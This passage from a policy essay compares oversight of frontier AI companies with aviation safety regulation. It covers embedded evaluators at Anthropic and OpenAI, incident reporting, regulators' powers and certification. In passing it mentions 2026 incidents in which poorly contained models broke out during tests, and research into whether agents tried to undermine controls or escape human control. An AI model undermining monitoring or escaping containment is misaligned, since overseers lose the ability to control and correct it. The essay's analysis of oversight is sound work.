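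In the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower terms. Until recently, OpenAI required outside testers to get its approval before publishing, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing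 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report that it wouldn't.

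Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls well short of this, because assessors can't read the company's internal chat and Apollo can speak freely only with approved employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

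Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but companies supply the access and free model use that it needs, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop a release. It can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings or walking out, and that might be expensive for a listed company.

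### Near misses, shared data and grounding

According to Yicai, the EU has a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations. California protects whistleblowers at AI companies. These arrangements are better suited to an employee who thinks the company is breaking the law than to an engineer who left a test connected to the internet by mistake and wants to help others avoid doing the same. In aviation, NASA collects reports of that second kind from pilots.

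METR came close to pooling the companies' data when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR showed them the draft but did not ask for their approval. Participation was voluntary, however, and any of the four could have dropped out quietly.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't. The declaration sets no deadlines, common limits on risk, or penalties for ignoring it.

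Governments are stronger at forcing companies to withdraw models. But when the White House made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used national security powers rather than a safety law. As a result, companies have no published standard to meet, and customers learn little about what was wrong with the models.

Grounding also works less well for AI than for aircraft. A company that withdraws a model from sale may keep using it internally, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, not customer use. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

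| Body or agreement | What it can force a company to do | Can it publish without the company's permission? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Provide documents, open a model to testing, fix it or withdraw it | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report the worst incidents | Only anonymous summaries of incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
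| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same | Yes, in annual reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Depends on its agreement with the company | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Nothing | Yes, apart from redactions in set categories | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Nothing | Mostly, subject to redactions and possible delays | None |
| Paris Call | Nothing | It has no investigators | None |

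### How oversight strengthens the market

A regulator can replace market pressure by requiring precautions that customers wouldn't pay for. It can also make the market work better by revealing failures, because customers, investors and courts can only punish the ones they know about.

In an earlier example, one in three victims noticed an AI intrusion and half of those could trace it to the company responsible, so the company expected to pay for a sixth of the harm. Under the cost curve in the opening section, it would take about 2.4 times the ideal risk. Suppose a duty to report every intrusion, backed by proper records, let 90% of victims learn of the intrusion and 90% of those identify the company. The company would then expect to pay for 81% of the harm and would take about 1.1 times the ideal risk, even if the regulator never fined anyone or wrote another rule.

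Buyers also need to compare companies, and voluntary disclosure doesn't let them do so reliably. Suppose one company searches all its records and finds four serious incidents, while a rival searches a tenth of its records and finds two. The rival looks twice as safe, though it is probably five times as dangerous. Anthropic is in roughly the first company's position, since it published incidents that nobody else had noticed. If all companies had the same duty to search and report, those that search most thoroughly would no longer look worse for it, and insurers would get the data they lack.

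Aviation's accident reports name the airline, so customers can use them to choose, while its near-miss reports protect the person who made the mistake. California's public summaries of AI incidents, by contrast, will cover the most serious ones but leave out the companies' names, so customers won't know whom to avoid.

### Could AI copy aviation's institutions?

In *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (2025), Dewey Murdick and Miriam Vogel, who then led a Georgetown University research center and an AI governance nonprofit, propose copying several of aviation's safety practices. AI systems would record what happened before a failure. Companies would have to report high-risk incidents and could report others confidentially without punishment. They also suggest legal protection for companies that take part. AI companies already keep many records (Anthropic searched about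 481 million of them), so a black box rule would mainly help by setting how long companies keep these records and who else may see them.

Kierans and colleagues favor certification by a federal body and point to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. It requires manufacturers to document the software at every stage, so outsiders can trace how each part meets its requirements. They argue that such rules helped aviation innovate, because companies with good documentation face less uncertainty about liability.

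Aviation learned its rules from decades of accidents that the industry survived, but a catastrophe caused by AI might not allow a second attempt. Some lessons can come from near misses instead, such as those of 2026, which killed nobody and revealed a good deal about how models behave when they are poorly contained. Lessons about one model may be out of date within a year, but a general precaution such as disconnecting tests from the internet will probably stay useful for longer. Near misses can't help with a disaster that comes without warning, though.

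A model's behavior is also much harder to certify than an airframe. Aviation authorities generally want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers meet this standard by analyzing each part and adding backups, because proving it with test flights would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. They can't yet analyze a neural network part by part in this way.

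Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make precise claims an auditor could check. She wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that standards can develop.

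Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers first state precise safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or disprove. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training didn't reward models for undermining controls and that models haven't tried to undermine them during internal use.

Another reply is that a regulator can certify a company as well as a product, as the FAA does with airlines. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development. The risk also depended on how OpenAI monitored and contained its agents. An inspector can check monitoring and containment without knowing how to certify the model.

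Regulators may not have the expertise to do even this. The EU's evaluation unit started enforcement with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA is far bigger and still missed the flaw in the 737 MAX, partly because it relied on what Boeing told it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says access isn't enough without expert evaluators and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

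Crash investigators show that a small agency can be effective. The National Transportation Safety Board has only about 400 employees, so it brings in engineers from the airline and the manufacturer while keeping control of the conclusions. An AI investigator could borrow experts from AI companies in the same way if it had the legal power to demand evidence.

Finally, a company might move to a country with weaker rules. The EU addresses this by regulating any company that supplies its market, wherever it is based, and few frontier developers would want to give up European customers. The United States similarly restricts airlines from countries whose safety oversight it considers inadequate. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organization, modeled partly on ICAO, that would certify countries. Members could refuse imports that depended on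 AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Restricting market access works well against a company that wants foreign customers, but less well against a company or government that develops a model for its own use. Such a model could still harm people in countries where it was never sold. Controls on chips could restrict these projects, but only if the countries that make the chips cooperate.
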